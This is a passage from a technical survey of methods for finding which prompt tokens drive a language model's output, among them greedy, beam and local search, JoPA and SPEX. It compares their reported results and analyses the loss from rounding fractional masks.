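3. Keep the token that gives the highest probability.
4. Stop if the original output is now the model's top prediction. Otherwise return to step 2.

In their illustration, the model has predicted "bark" as the last word of a sentence about loud and hungry dogs. The search has already chosen "dogs", and it tests each other word alongside it:

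| Words kept | Probability of "bark" |
|---|---|
| dogs, and | 0.03 |
| dogs, The | 0.04 |
| dogs, hungry | 0.13 |
| dogs, loud | 0.41 |

The search adds "loud" to the explanation and continues if some other word is still more probable than "bark". Because each score depends on the tokens already chosen, the search can find a word that is useful only together with "dogs".

Greedy search for five tokens in a 200-token prompt takes 200 + 199 + 198 + 197 + 196 = 990 forward passes, or about 20 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. Each pass takes little compute because the model processes at most five tokens. Vafa and colleagues put the total work for an explanation of $m$ tokens at $O(m^3n)$. If $m$ grows no faster than the cube root of $n$, this total grows no faster than the $O(n^2)$ work of one pass over the full prompt. Greedy search also works for the remove question, but there every pass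 covers nearly the whole prompt.

In one prompt from the main test, a traveller lands in Japan and, after an unrelated distractor sentence, mentions staying in the capital. GPT-2 completes the prompt with "Tokyo". Vafa and colleagues compared greedy search with methods that rank all the tokens once and then add them in that order until the model makes its original prediction. For 40 prompts, they also found the smallest sufficient set by exhaustive search.

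| Method | Average tokens | Size relative to the smallest set | Explanations with no distractor words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 7.1 | 1.2 | 43% |
| Attention, all layers | 14.5 | 2.6 | 2% |
| Attention, last layer | 16.7 | 2.9 | 13% |
| Size of the gradient | 22.5 | 4.1 | 6% |
| Integrated gradients | 28.1 | 5.2 | 0% |

Integrated gradients adds up a token's gradients along a path from a zero embedding to the real one. Nearly every explanation from every method contained the word that mattered, such as "Japan". The methods differed in how much else they included, and even greedy search included part of the distractor more than half the time. These results are for the model fine-tuned on incomplete contexts, so greedy search's explanations may be further from the minimum on an ordinary model.

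In a translation test, Vafa and colleagues joined two unrelated pairs, each a sentence and its translation, and counted how often the explanation for a word in one translation used words from the other pair. Greedy explanations contained an average of 0.12 source words from the other pair, compared with 0.40 for explanations chosen by gradient size, the best alternative on this measure. But 9 percent of greedy explanations contained at least one such word, compared with 6 percent of those chosen by gradient size.

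Greedy search over token subsets is borrowed from set cover, the problem of covering a collection of items with as few sets as possible. In set cover, greedy search comes within a logarithmic factor of the best solution because a set never adds more new items as the cover grows. The guarantee does not carry over to tokens that are complements, because a token can add more once its complement has been chosen.

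Greedy search solves the example with tokens A, B, C and D, in which only the pairs A–B and C–D have any effect. No single token helps, so the first choice is arbitrary, but the second step always finds its partner because every token in the example has one. If the same four tokens were part of a 200-token prompt, an arbitrary first choice would be one of them only 2 percent of the time.

Greedy search also never removes a chosen token, even if later additions make it unnecessary. Trying to drop each one at the end takes one pass per token and can only shorten the explanation.

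### Keeping several partial answers

Beam search reduces the dependence on early choices by carrying several partial answers forward. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use it to search over orders in which to remove tokens. Their version of comprehensiveness averages the drop over every stage of the removal:

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{l=0}^{n}\bigl[f(x)-f(\tilde x^{(l)})\bigr]$$

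Here $f$ is the probability of the original output and $\tilde x^{(l)}$ is the input without the first $l$ tokens in the order. Sufficiency, $\sigma$, is the same average when the tokens are added back, starting from an empty input. The search maximises $\kappa-\sigma$. At each step, it extends each of its $B$ partial orders by every remaining token and keeps the $B$ extensions with the best scores so far, until the orders are complete. With $B=1$, this is greedy search.

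Zhou and Shah tested the method on a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, using film-review sentences averaging 19 words. They compared it with removing words one at a time and with LIME, which fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input.

| Method | $\kappa-\sigma$ | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0.469 | not reported |
| LIME | 0.649 | 4.75 |
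| Beam search, $B=1$ | 0.697 | 0.38 |
| Beam search, $B=100$ | 0.720 | 4.37 |

Most of the improvement over separate scores comes from rescoring the words after each removal. Widening the beam from 1 to 100 adds only 0.023. Either greedy search misses few interactions in these sentences, or a beam of 100 misses them too.

An order provides an explanation of every size, since one can stop after any number of tokens. But the sets are nested, so one order may not be able to give the best set at every size. In the doctor-and-patient example, the best single word to remove is "story", while the best pair does not contain it. For a fixed budget $k$, it is better to stop after $k$ removals and rank the candidates by their current fit. It is also far cheaper, as these upper limits for a 200-token prompt and the remove question show:

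| Beam width | Five removals | Complete order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 passes, 20 seconds | 20,100 passes, 6.7 minutes |
| 10 | 8,100 passes, 2.7 minutes | 199,200 passes, 1.1 hours |
| 100 | 79,200 passes, 26 minutes | 1,990,200 passes, 11 hours |

Scoring sufficiency as well doubles the time needed to find a complete order. That time also grows with the square of the prompt length, so a beam search of width 1 would take 2.8 hours on a 1,000-token prompt. Removing only five tokens would still take less than two minutes.

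Any search that optimises the metric directly may find words whose removal happens to disrupt the model's prediction. To test for this, Zhou and Shah added random noise to each method's ranking, reasoning that accidental effects would disappear when the surrounding words changed. The beam-search ranking lost slightly more than the others on some metrics but stayed ahead on $\kappa$ and $\sigma$.

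Zhou and Shah also trained models on data with random labels and inserted text that revealed the label. When only one class had an inserted sentence, beam search placed 92 percent of the inserted words at the top of its ranking, compared with 84 percent for LIME. When both classes had one, LIME did better, with 72 percent compared with 67 percent for beam search. They say this is because removing words does not recreate an input of the opposite class.

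Neither test addresses the model's odd response to fragments in general. Madsen and colleagues note that Zhou and Shah left this problem open, and suggest using the search on models fine-tuned with masked inputs.

### Gradient-guided swaps

A different approach is to start with a complete set of $k$ tokens and improve it by exchanging one token at a time. Chang and colleagues do this in JoPA, using a gradient to decide which exchanges to try. For the remove question, the algorithm is:

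1. Set every mask entry to 1 and compute the gradient of the drop in probability, $p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x_m)$, with respect to each entry. Let $g_i$ be the absolute value for token $i$.
2. Remove the $k$ tokens with the largest $g_i$.
3. Draw one kept token and one removed token at random, favouring large values of $g_i$ in both draws.
4. Exchange them and run the model on the new mask.
5. Keep the exchange if the original output has become less probable. Otherwise undo it.
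6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a fixed number of times and return the current mask.

The search needs only one backward pass, and each later step takes one forward pass. The gradient in step 1 comes from a relaxation, because it describes the effect of changing a mask entry slightly, but the algorithm uses it only to choose which masks to try. A misleading gradient can waste passes or leave the search with a poor set, but it cannot make a mask's reported fit wrong.

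The gradient may mislead for three reasons. If the mask multiplies the embeddings, the normalisation in LLaMA-2, one of the models in the experiments, hides most of each token's effect on the first attention layer. The absolute value does not distinguish tokens whose removal would make the output more probable from those whose removal would make it less probable. The algorithm also never updates $g$, so it cannot account for how removing one token changes the importance of another.

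The draws in step 3 have a further problem as printed. The probability of drawing token $i$ as the kept token is

$$\frac{\exp(m_ig_i)}{\sum_j\exp(m_jg_j)}.$$

The draw for a kept token can still select one that is already removed, because a removed token has $m_i=0$ and $\exp(0)=1$. The draw for a removed token can likewise select a kept one. If both draws return kept tokens, or both return removed ones, exchanging their mask entries changes nothing and wastes a forward pass. The exchange always preserves the budget of $k$ removed tokens.

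How often this happens depends on the size of the gradients. The probability of a long output is tiny, and its gradient usually is too. Every token then has almost the same chance of being selected, and with 200 tokens and $k=3$, only about 3 percent of proposed exchanges would change the mask. Chang and colleagues describe the gradient magnitudes as normalised, so their code may rescale them or handle the draws differently. Setting the excluded entries to minus infinity before applying the formula would solve the problem.

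The formula also favours restoring the removed tokens with the largest gradients, which are the most important by that measure. This helps the search explore, but weighting the draw towards small gradients would seem more natural.

### What JoPA achieved

Chang and colleagues tested the method on 108 instructions from Alpaca, 120 items from a technology newsletter (tldr_news) and 100 questions from mental-health counselling (MHC). They explained the replies of LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B with $k=3$. The table gives the average probability ratios from the first version of the paper; lower ratios are better.

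| Model and dataset | Random removal | Integrated gradients | One at a time | JoPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, Alpaca | 0.842 | 0.726 | 0.602 | 0.549 |
| LLaMA-2, tldr_news | 0.944 | 0.817 | 0.910 | 0.604 |
| LLaMA-2, MHC | 0.958 | 0.836 | 0.760 | 0.710 |
| Vicuna, Alpaca | 0.891 | 0.835 | 0.654 | 0.589 |
| Vicuna, tldr_news | 0.891 | 0.821 | 0.376 | 0.317 |
| Vicuna, MHC | 0.972 | 0.941 | 0.811 | 0.783 |

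JoPA has the lowest ratio in every row, but by a large margin only on tldr_news with LLaMA-2. In the other five rows, removing tokens one at a time achieves 83 to 91 percent of JoPA's reduction. Interactions may matter little for most of these prompts, or about 50 exchanges may be too few to find the interactions that matter. Chang and colleagues attribute the larger gaps on LLaMA-2 to its being better at inferring missing words, but without the LLaMA-2 row for tldr_news, there is no consistent difference between the models.

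They also measured what the gradient contributes by replacing it with uniform random choices. The figures are the average log-likelihood of the original output, so lower is again better.

| Version | 1 step | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −42.4 | −56.4 | −69.4 |
| Random first set | −33.9 | −50.8 | −66.4 |
| Uniform random exchanges | −41.8 | −53.8 | −67.5 |

Using the gradient to choose the first set speeds up the search. With a random first set, the search takes 50 steps to reach a value that the full method passes before step 40. An analyst who has output probabilities but no gradients could use the same search and run it a little longer. All three versions are still improving at step 50, and the full method gains more than 2 in its last ten steps, so a single exchange would probably still improve many of the final masks.

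These figures are hard to reconcile with the probability ratios. A fall of 27 in log-likelihood divides the probability of the whole output by about 500 billion, while the average ratios lie between 0.3 and 0.8. A few prompts with enormous drops could account for this, but the reported ratio seems more likely to be an average per output token. If so, a ratio of 0.604 is a much larger change than it appears, because the reduction per token compounds over a long reply.

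JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt on LLaMA-2, while the Captum software library's version of the one-at-a-time method took 1,170 to 1,807 seconds. This gap reflects the software much more than the computation the two approaches require. Chang and colleagues explain that Captum's version regenerates the output token by token for each removal. If the original output is supplied, removing tokens one at a time takes a single forward pass per prompt token, which would be at most a few hundred passes here.

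### The searches on the doctor-and-patient example

With the earlier invented numbers, greedy removal takes out "his" and "story" for a drop of 0.30, although removing "doctor" and "patient" gives 0.60. Exchanging one word at a time cannot repair this choice, because the best of the four possible exchanges, removing "patient" instead of "his", gives a drop of only 0.23.

JoPA accepts only improvements, so once at "his" and "story" it would stay there however long it ran. It would start there if its gradient ranked the words by their separate effects. On a real model the gradient may rank them differently, and Chang and colleagues present the doctor story as a case their method handles well.

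The search does better when it starts from any other pair. If it always takes the best exchange, it reaches "doctor" and "patient" in one step. If it tries exchanges in random order and takes the first improvement, it ends at the right pair half the time and at "his" and "story" the other half. Five restarts from random pairs then find the best answer 97 percent of the time. Hase and colleagues also run several searches in parallel, in a method called Parallel Local Search. On a long prompt, few random starts include "doctor" or "patient", and a search may settle elsewhere before it tries them.

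Beam search succeeds with a width of 3. It first keeps "story", "his" and "patient", and then finds that adding "doctor" to "patient" gives 0.60. A width of 2 drops "patient" after the first step and fails. For a budget of two, a beam of width $B$ finds a hidden pair only if at least one member is among the $B$ tokens that score highest on their own. With four candidate words, a width of 3 tests every pair, so beam search takes more computation here than exhaustive search would. If "patient" ranked 40th in a 200-token prompt, the beam would need a width of 40 and would test 7,180 of the 19,900 pairs.

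A search that is stuck can also try exchanging two tokens at once. For five removed tokens in a 200-token prompt, testing all 975 single exchanges takes about 20 seconds, and testing all 189,150 double exchanges takes about an hour. Simulated annealing occasionally accepts a worse mask, so it could move from "his" and "story" to "patient" and "story", and from there to the best pair. Zhou and Shah suggest annealing for metrics that beam search cannot handle, but they did not test it on explanations.

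### From sentences to words

All these searches become easier when there are fewer units to choose from. MExGen, the method Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025) present in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, starts with large units and divides only the important ones. It scores each sentence, splits the highest-scoring few into phrases or words if their scores also exceed a threshold, and scores the resulting mix of units again.

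Suppose a 200-token prompt has 20 sentences of ten tokens each. Removing one sentence at a time takes 20 passes. If the method then splits three of the sentences into tokens, the second round takes 47 passes, one for each of the 17 remaining sentences and 30 tokens. The total is 67 passes, compared with 200 for removing every token one at a time.

The saving is much larger for a search over subsets. Testing every set of three sentences takes 1,140 passes, and testing every set of five tokens within the best three sentences takes another 142,506. The whole search takes about 48 minutes, whereas testing every set of five tokens in the prompt would take 1.6 years. This combination goes beyond MExGen, which scores each unit but does not search for the best set.

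The method can miss interactions in the first round. If "doctor" and "patient" are in different sentences, removing either sentence alone may have little effect, and the method will then split neither. Testing sentences in pairs would reveal the interaction, and 20 sentences form only 190 pairs.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried three ways of scoring the units. One removes units one at a time, and the other two also remove small groups but still give each unit its own score. All three nearly always beat PartitionSHAP, which divides the text into spans of tokens, though PartitionSHAP did slightly better in one of eight comparisons. With Llama-3-8B answering questions about short passages, the areas under the curve of output change were 54.9 for single removals, 56.4 and 57.0 for the group methods, and 38.5 for PartitionSHAP.

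Removing units one at a time worked nearly as well as the group methods throughout. This could mean that interactions between units were weak in these tasks, but a method that reduces its results to one score per unit cannot make full use of an interaction, even when it samples the right groups.

MExGen also works when a system returns text without probabilities. It instead scores how similar the reply to the altered prompt is to the original reply. The choice of similarity measure affects the explanation.

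### Fitting a simpler model and optimising that

The other way to save forward passes is to run the model on a sample of masks, fit a simpler function to the results, and search that function instead. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use functions of the form

$$\hat f(m)=\sum_{T}F(T)\,(-1)^{\sum_{i\in T}m_i},$$

where each $T$ is a group of tokens. A group contributes $+F(T)$ if the mask keeps an even number of its tokens and $-F(T)$ if it keeps an odd number. With all $2^n$ groups, this formula can represent any function of the mask. The method relies on most of the coefficients being close to zero and on the large ones belonging to small groups.

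One example in the SPEX paper is the review sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score words separately assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the double negative as an interaction between the two words.

For the drop in probability in the doctor-and-patient example, six coefficients are enough to reproduce every single and paired removal:

| Group | Coefficient |
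|---|---|
| no tokens (a constant) | 0.3125 |
| doctor | 0.1475 |
| patient | 0.1525 |
| his | 0.0500 |
| story | 0.1000 |
| doctor, patient | 0.1375 |

Removing "doctor" and "patient" gives 0.3125 + 0.1475 + 0.1525 − 0.05 − 0.10 + 0.1375 = 0.60. The single-word coefficients for "doctor" and "patient" are the largest of the four, because each averages over all masks, half of which remove the other word. A linear model fitted to such masks would therefore also give the right pair. It would fail on the example with tokens A, B, C and D, where all four tokens get the same weight and only the group terms distinguish A–B and C–D from the useless pairs.

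SPEX uses masks based on error-correcting codes. Each important group of features produces a pattern of sign changes across the masks, and a decoding algorithm can use that pattern to identify the features in the group. For 100 features, SPEX needs about 20,000 forward passes.

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, report that a cheaper variant is equally accurate with about a tenth as many. It takes these steps:

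1. Draw random masks and run the model on each.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many small decision trees, to the results.
3. Convert the trees into the coefficients $F(T)$ and keep the largest, of which about 200 are enough.
4. Find the mask with $r$ removed tokens that changes $\hat f$ the most.

Trees suit this task because interactions in language models tend to be hierarchical. In two tasks, Butler and colleagues found that when a group had a large coefficient, so did more than 80 percent of the groups formed by removing one of its members. A tree can find the smaller group first and then extend it. The trees did much worse in simulations without this structure.

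Step 4 is still a search over subsets, which can be hard in principle, but the function now has about 200 terms instead of billions of weights. An integer-programming solver solves it in negligible time compared with running the language model. For removals from a 200-token prompt, Butler and colleagues' method would use about 12,000 masks, which take four minutes to run at 50 passes a second.

The solver finds the best mask for $\hat f$, not for the language model. If $\hat f$ is within $\delta$ of the true probability on every mask with $r$ removed tokens, the chosen mask's shortfall is at most $2\delta$. But there is no practical way to check this for every mask. Butler and colleagues measure accuracy on random masks, which remove about half the tokens, whereas the masks in step 4 remove only a few, so $\hat f$ can fit well on average but poorly on the masks in step 4.

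They therefore also ran the model on the chosen masks. Across four datasets, the features selected by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20 percent more than the features selected by LASSO, a linear model that sets most weights to zero. Two of the datasets involved 8-billion-parameter Llama models answering questions. With the same number of masks, SPEX beat LASSO on only one dataset because it needs more samples. Exchanges starting from the chosen mask could then correct some of the fitted function's errors.

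*RoPE-LIME* (Picov and Goru, 2026) calls a commercial model only once, to write the reply. A smaller open model then computes how probable that reply is under different masks, and a linear model fitted to the results scores the words. On 50 questions with hand-labelled important words, this reached an F1 of 0.508, compared with 0.368 for an earlier method that queried the commercial model for every mask. However, the linear model has no terms for interactions, and only the small model was run with the masks. Picov and Goru did not check whether removing the chosen words changes the commercial model's reply.

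## What measurements show about the loss

Chang and colleagues developed JoPA partly because they distrust rounding. They write that the error from turning a continuous mask back into a discrete one "can also be quite significant" and can make the explanation worse. The main experiments in the 2024 version of their paper do not test this claim, because none of the methods they compare with JoPA optimises a continuous mask.

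JoPA's ablation comes closest to measuring the loss, since its exchanges greatly improve on its first set of tokens. But that set comes from one gradient at the full prompt, and an optimiser that adjusted the mask for hundreds of steps might rank the tokens quite differently.

### Three numbers to compare

To measure what rounding does to an explanation, an experiment has to report three numbers, all with the same metric, removal rule and budget:

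- the fit of the fractional mask when the optimiser stops, without any penalty term
- the fit of the rounded mask
- the fit of the best 0-or-1 mask within the budget, found by exhaustive search

The rounding loss is the first number minus the second, and the shortfall is the third minus the second. These invented cases show how far apart the two can be:

| Case | Fractional | Rounded | Best | Rounding loss | Shortfall |
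|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep two tokens; the optimiser sets ten entries to 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Remove two words; the optimiser settles on "his" and "story" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Keep two of A, B, C and D; every keep probability is 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.51 | 0 |

In the first case, the optimiser reports a fit of 0.75, which no pair of tokens can reach. Rounding happens to select the best pair, so a better search would not improve the explanation.

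In the second case, every entry has already reached 0 or 1, so no rounding rule would change the answer. The explanation is still poor, because removing "doctor" and "patient" would have lowered the probability by twice as much.

The third case is the earlier four-token example. The average fit includes many useless masks, but a good rounding rule can still produce a good pair, so the rounding loss is negative.

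As with the tokeniser vocabularies, the rounding loss is an upper limit on the shortfall if the optimiser has found the best fractional mask. Gradient descent may not find that mask, as in the second case, and then even a rounding loss of zero puts no limit on the shortfall.

The third number is practical to compute on short prompts. Testing every set of five tokens in a hundred 20-token prompts would take about nine hours at 50 forward passes a second. On a 200-token prompt, exhaustive search is still practical for pairs of tokens. Optimising a fractional mask for 300 steps adds about 12 seconds per prompt.

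### Six datasets and an equal number of passes

Hase and colleagues measured the second number for several search methods, and measured the third only on their shortest texts. They used six classification datasets. Two have short texts. SNLI averages 24 tokens, and the 500 shortest test sentences, which they took from SST-2, average 11. The other four pair a question or claim with a longer document, which averages 120 tokens in BoolQ, 279 in FEVER (checking claims against Wikipedia), 315 in MultiRC (reading comprehension) and 482 in Evidence Inference (reports of medical trials). The searches never removed tokens from the question or claim.

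For each dataset, they trained ten BERT models in the ordinary way and ten more on masked inputs, and explained predictions on 500 texts. Each method could use a total of 1,000 forward and backward passes per explanation. They removed tokens by blocking attention to them. They averaged sufficiency scores over masks that keep 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the tokens, and comprehensiveness scores over masks that remove those percentages.

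One method, Gradient Search, is a random-mask relaxation. Each token has a score that determines the probability of keeping it. Each update draws one mask with the Gumbel-softmax method, runs the model and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. A penalty pushes the expected number of kept tokens towards 5 percent of the text. The search computes the metric itself every 20 updates, and at the end it uses the scores from the best check. Since each update takes a forward and a backward pass, the budget allows fewer than 500 updates.

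Their own proposal, Parallel Local Search, never uses a gradient:

1. Divide the 1,000 passes among ten runs, and start each run from a random mask of the required size.
2. Propose a new mask by exchanging a kept token with a removed one. If any run has already tested that mask, continue exchanging at random until a new one appears.
3. Run the model on the proposed mask and move to it only if it scores better than the current one.
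4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each run has used its 100 passes, then return the best mask from all ten runs.

Hase and colleagues also tried simulated annealing, but preferred to accept only improvements.

Random search, the simplest comparison, draws masks of the required size and keeps the best. The table gives the results for the ordinary BERT models in percentage points of probability. Lower sufficiency and higher comprehensiveness are better.

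| Dataset | Sufficiency, gradient | Sufficiency, random | Sufficiency, local | Comprehensiveness, gradient | Comprehensiveness, random | Comprehensiveness, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 17.55 | −1.54 | −1.65 | 53.15 | 87.36 | 87.95 |
| BoolQ | 5.12 | −0.58 | −1.17 | 30.04 | 55.78 | 72.78 |
| Evidence Inference | −10.57 | −17.05 | −20.76 | 31.73 | 42.81 | 56.31 |
| FEVER | 0.66 | −1.51 | −2.04 | 19.26 | 32.47 | 37.72 |
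| MultiRC | −0.09 | −7.42 | −10.17 | 20.16 | 35.29 | 39.95 |

Parallel Local Search was the only method that consistently beat random search. Its largest lead was 17 points, for comprehensiveness on BoolQ. It also beat both LIME and random search in all four comparisons on RoBERTa models. Hase and colleagues tested these models only on SNLI and FEVER, and only after training them on masked inputs.

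Gradient Search did worse than random search in every row, on both metrics, and again on the models trained with masked inputs. The gaps in these 20 comparisons range from 2 to 35 points. For comprehensiveness on BoolQ, Parallel Local Search beat Gradient Search by an average of 42.7 points, so Gradient Search falls short of the best possible score by at least that much on average.

For the same number of passes, Gradient Search took about ten hours to explain 500 predictions at one size on Evidence Inference, while Parallel Local Search, which can process its ten runs together, took about five.

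### Why the comparison does not isolate rounding

It is tempting to read these results as proof that rounding ruins a relaxed mask. But Hase and colleagues do not report the fit of the relaxed solution before they turn its scores into tokens, so the rounding loss is unknown. Other features of Gradient Search could explain its poor results:

- It drew one mask per update, which makes the gradient noisy, and had fewer than 500 updates in which to average out the noise.
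- Its size penalty aimed at 5 percent of the tokens, while the evaluation also used masks of 10, 20 and 50 percent.
- Hase and colleagues tuned its settings for sufficiency on a sample from BoolQ, and comprehensiveness or another dataset may need different ones.

They also describe the masks in the forward pass as discrete, so the model should not have relied on partly kept tokens. Choosing the highest-scoring tokens at the end can still go wrong, but the regular checks limit this problem because they score the masks that the search would return.

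Another of their methods, Ordered Search, gives some evidence about cutting a list of scores at the top $k$. It uses 250 passes to find LIME's token weights and the other 750 to test subsets in order of their total weight, so the first subset it tests is LIME's top $k$. On SNLI with the ordinary models, LIME alone had a sufficiency of 20.00, while Ordered Search reached −1.45. Testing alternatives to the top $k$ improved sufficiency by about 21 points, even though the weights came from a quarter as many passes.

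On the four datasets with longer texts, however, Ordered Search had slightly lower comprehensiveness than LIME. In a long text, the first 750 subsets probably differ only in their lowest-ranked tokens, so testing them does little to correct a poor ranking. Even the SNLI result measures the benefit of checking more subsets rather than a rounding loss, because LIME's weights are not a fractional mask whose fit could be measured before rounding.

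A gradient can also mislead a search that uses only discrete masks. Taylor Search uses the gradient at the current mask to predict which exchange will help most, and it did worse than random search in 23 of 24 comparisons across the six datasets.

### What exhaustive search found on short texts

Hase and colleagues could test every mask on the 500 shortest SST-2 sentences and find the true optimum. Each shortfall below is the difference, in percentage points, between a method's score and that optimum.

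| Method | Sufficiency, ordinary model | Sufficiency, masked training | Comprehensiveness, ordinary model | Comprehensiveness, masked training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2.89 | 3.24 | 3.87 | 3.51 |
| Taylor Search | 1.00 | 2.34 | 10.64 | 10.35 |
| Random search | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Parallel Local Search | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Parallel Local Search matched the optimum on sufficiency and came within 0.01 points of it on comprehensiveness. This is weak evidence of how well it searches, because its budget exceeded the number of possible masks. Even a 12-token sentence has only 924 subsets of six tokens, and a search that never repeats a mask can test them all with 1,000 passes. An average FEVER document has about $10^{23}$ ways to choose 5 percent of its tokens. Parallel Local Search was still improving there when its budget ran out, so its masks on long texts also fell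 short of the optimum.

LIME's row is more informative. On short film-review sentences, a good ranking by separate weights fell 3 to 4 points short of the optimum. This shortfall is modest, but it could be larger on longer prompts, where there is more room for interactions between tokens. Gradient Search is missing from the comparison, so its shortfall is unknown even where the optimum is known.

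A mask with no shortfall is best only by the chosen metric. Hase and colleagues discuss an objection by De Cao and colleagues, who imagine a model that decides whether a sequence has more 8s than 1s. Keeping a single 8 preserves the answer "more 8s", so it is a perfect answer to the keep question, even though the model counted all the digits. Hase and colleagues reply that the fault then lies in the objective, not the search. Fixing it would require defining what it means for the model to use a token and searching for that instead.

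### When passes are scarce

The main comparison gave the search methods an advantage because they used about four times as many passes in total as LIME. LIME produces one ranking and can cut it at all four sizes, while a search has to start again for each size, using 1,000 passes each time.

Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a total of 1,000 passes for all four sizes, which gave the searches 250 per size. Search methods were significantly better than LIME in 15 of 24 comparisons, and LIME was better in 8. Seven of those 8 measured comprehensiveness, and all seven were on the datasets with longer documents.

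Parallel Local Search also lost much of its lead over random search. On FEVER with the ordinary models, its comprehensiveness was 25.81, below random search at 29.13 and LIME at 33.86. Each of its ten runs had only 25 passes, too few to move far from a random starting mask in a text of 279 tokens. Fewer runs might have worked better at this budget. For a long prompt and a few hundred passes, ranking tokens by separate weights may therefore be the better choice for the remove question, even though it ignores interactions.

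### A case in which rounding helped

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *Differentiable Virtual-Slot Partitioning for Adaptive Tokenization in Vision Transformers* that rounding can be almost harmless for image models. These models divide a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. To save computation, the method decides whether to keep all four tokens in each block of four patches or replace them with one coarse token covering the same area. During training, a value $\alpha$ blends the two options, where 1 means four fine tokens and 0 means one coarse token. After training, the method rounds each block's $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 using a threshold of 0.5.

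He and colleagues measured the score before and after rounding on nine trained models. The table shows one from each task.

| Task | Fractional values | After rounding |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (ImageNet) | 75.06 | 75.33 |
| Labelling street scenes (Cityscapes) | 70.92 | 71.66 |
| Detecting objects (COCO) | 57.48 | 57.72 |

The score rose on all nine, by 0.07 to 0.74 points, so the rounding loss was negative. On ImageNet, only about 5 percent of images received a different prediction. For the smallest model, rounding corrected 758 predictions and made 625 correct ones wrong. The average doesn't show these changes in both directions, and they matter more when someone wants to explain one particular output.

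The change was small because most values were already near 0 or 1, as they were for the larger tokeniser vocabularies. No more than 3.5 percent lay between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with the 20 percent expected if the values were spread evenly.

The loss from rounding also depends on how the relaxation is designed. Four identical copies of a coarse token would attract four times as much attention as one, so He and colleagues give each copy a weight of $(1+3\alpha)/4$. The four copies count as one token at $\alpha=0$ and as four at $\alpha=1$, so the relaxed model agrees exactly with the discrete one at both ends. Training without this correction lowered the COCO score after rounding by 1.59 points. A prompt mask has a similar mismatch if the optimiser shrinks embeddings to zero but the analyst tests the explanation by deleting the tokens.

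### Why the image result may not carry over to prompts

Rounding a block to 0 leaves a coarser picture of the same area, while rounding a prompt token to 0 removes the word. Intermediate values also behave differently. At $\alpha=0.2$, the four copies have a combined weight of 1.6 tokens, in proportion to $\alpha$. A prompt token scaled to 0.2 can still pass nearly all of its signal to the first attention layer, so leaving it there can give an optimiser a larger gain.

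He and colleagues also trained one network to choose the values for many images. A prompt explanation usually needs a separate optimisation for each prompt, so the values have less chance to move close to 0 or 1. Their models also kept far more of the input than a short prompt explanation does. On ImageNet, the smallest model kept an average of 35 of 49 blocks in full detail, so one wrong choice mattered less than it would in an explanation of five tokens.

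The experiment also does not measure how far the learned choices fall short of the best possible ones. At equal token counts on ImageNet, the learned choices beat random ones by 2.74 and 2.29 points on the two models, but finding the best choice for one image would mean testing up to $2^{49}$ combinations.

Masks over a language model's components, such as its attention heads, also provide only indirect evidence. The head masks of Zou and colleagues are exact, so there is no fractional fit for rounding to worsen, and the pruned models of Huang and colleagues can keep fractional multipliers, so they need not be rounded. A small rounding loss on components would show that an optimiser can push mask entries to 0 or 1 in a language model, but not how the model responds to a partly present word.

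A prompt mask would need checking even if its values were spread like those in the image models' masks. In a 200-token prompt, 3.5 percent is seven tokens. If those seven had mask values between 0.4 and 0.6 and the budget were five tokens, there would be more undecided tokens than the explanation could contain.
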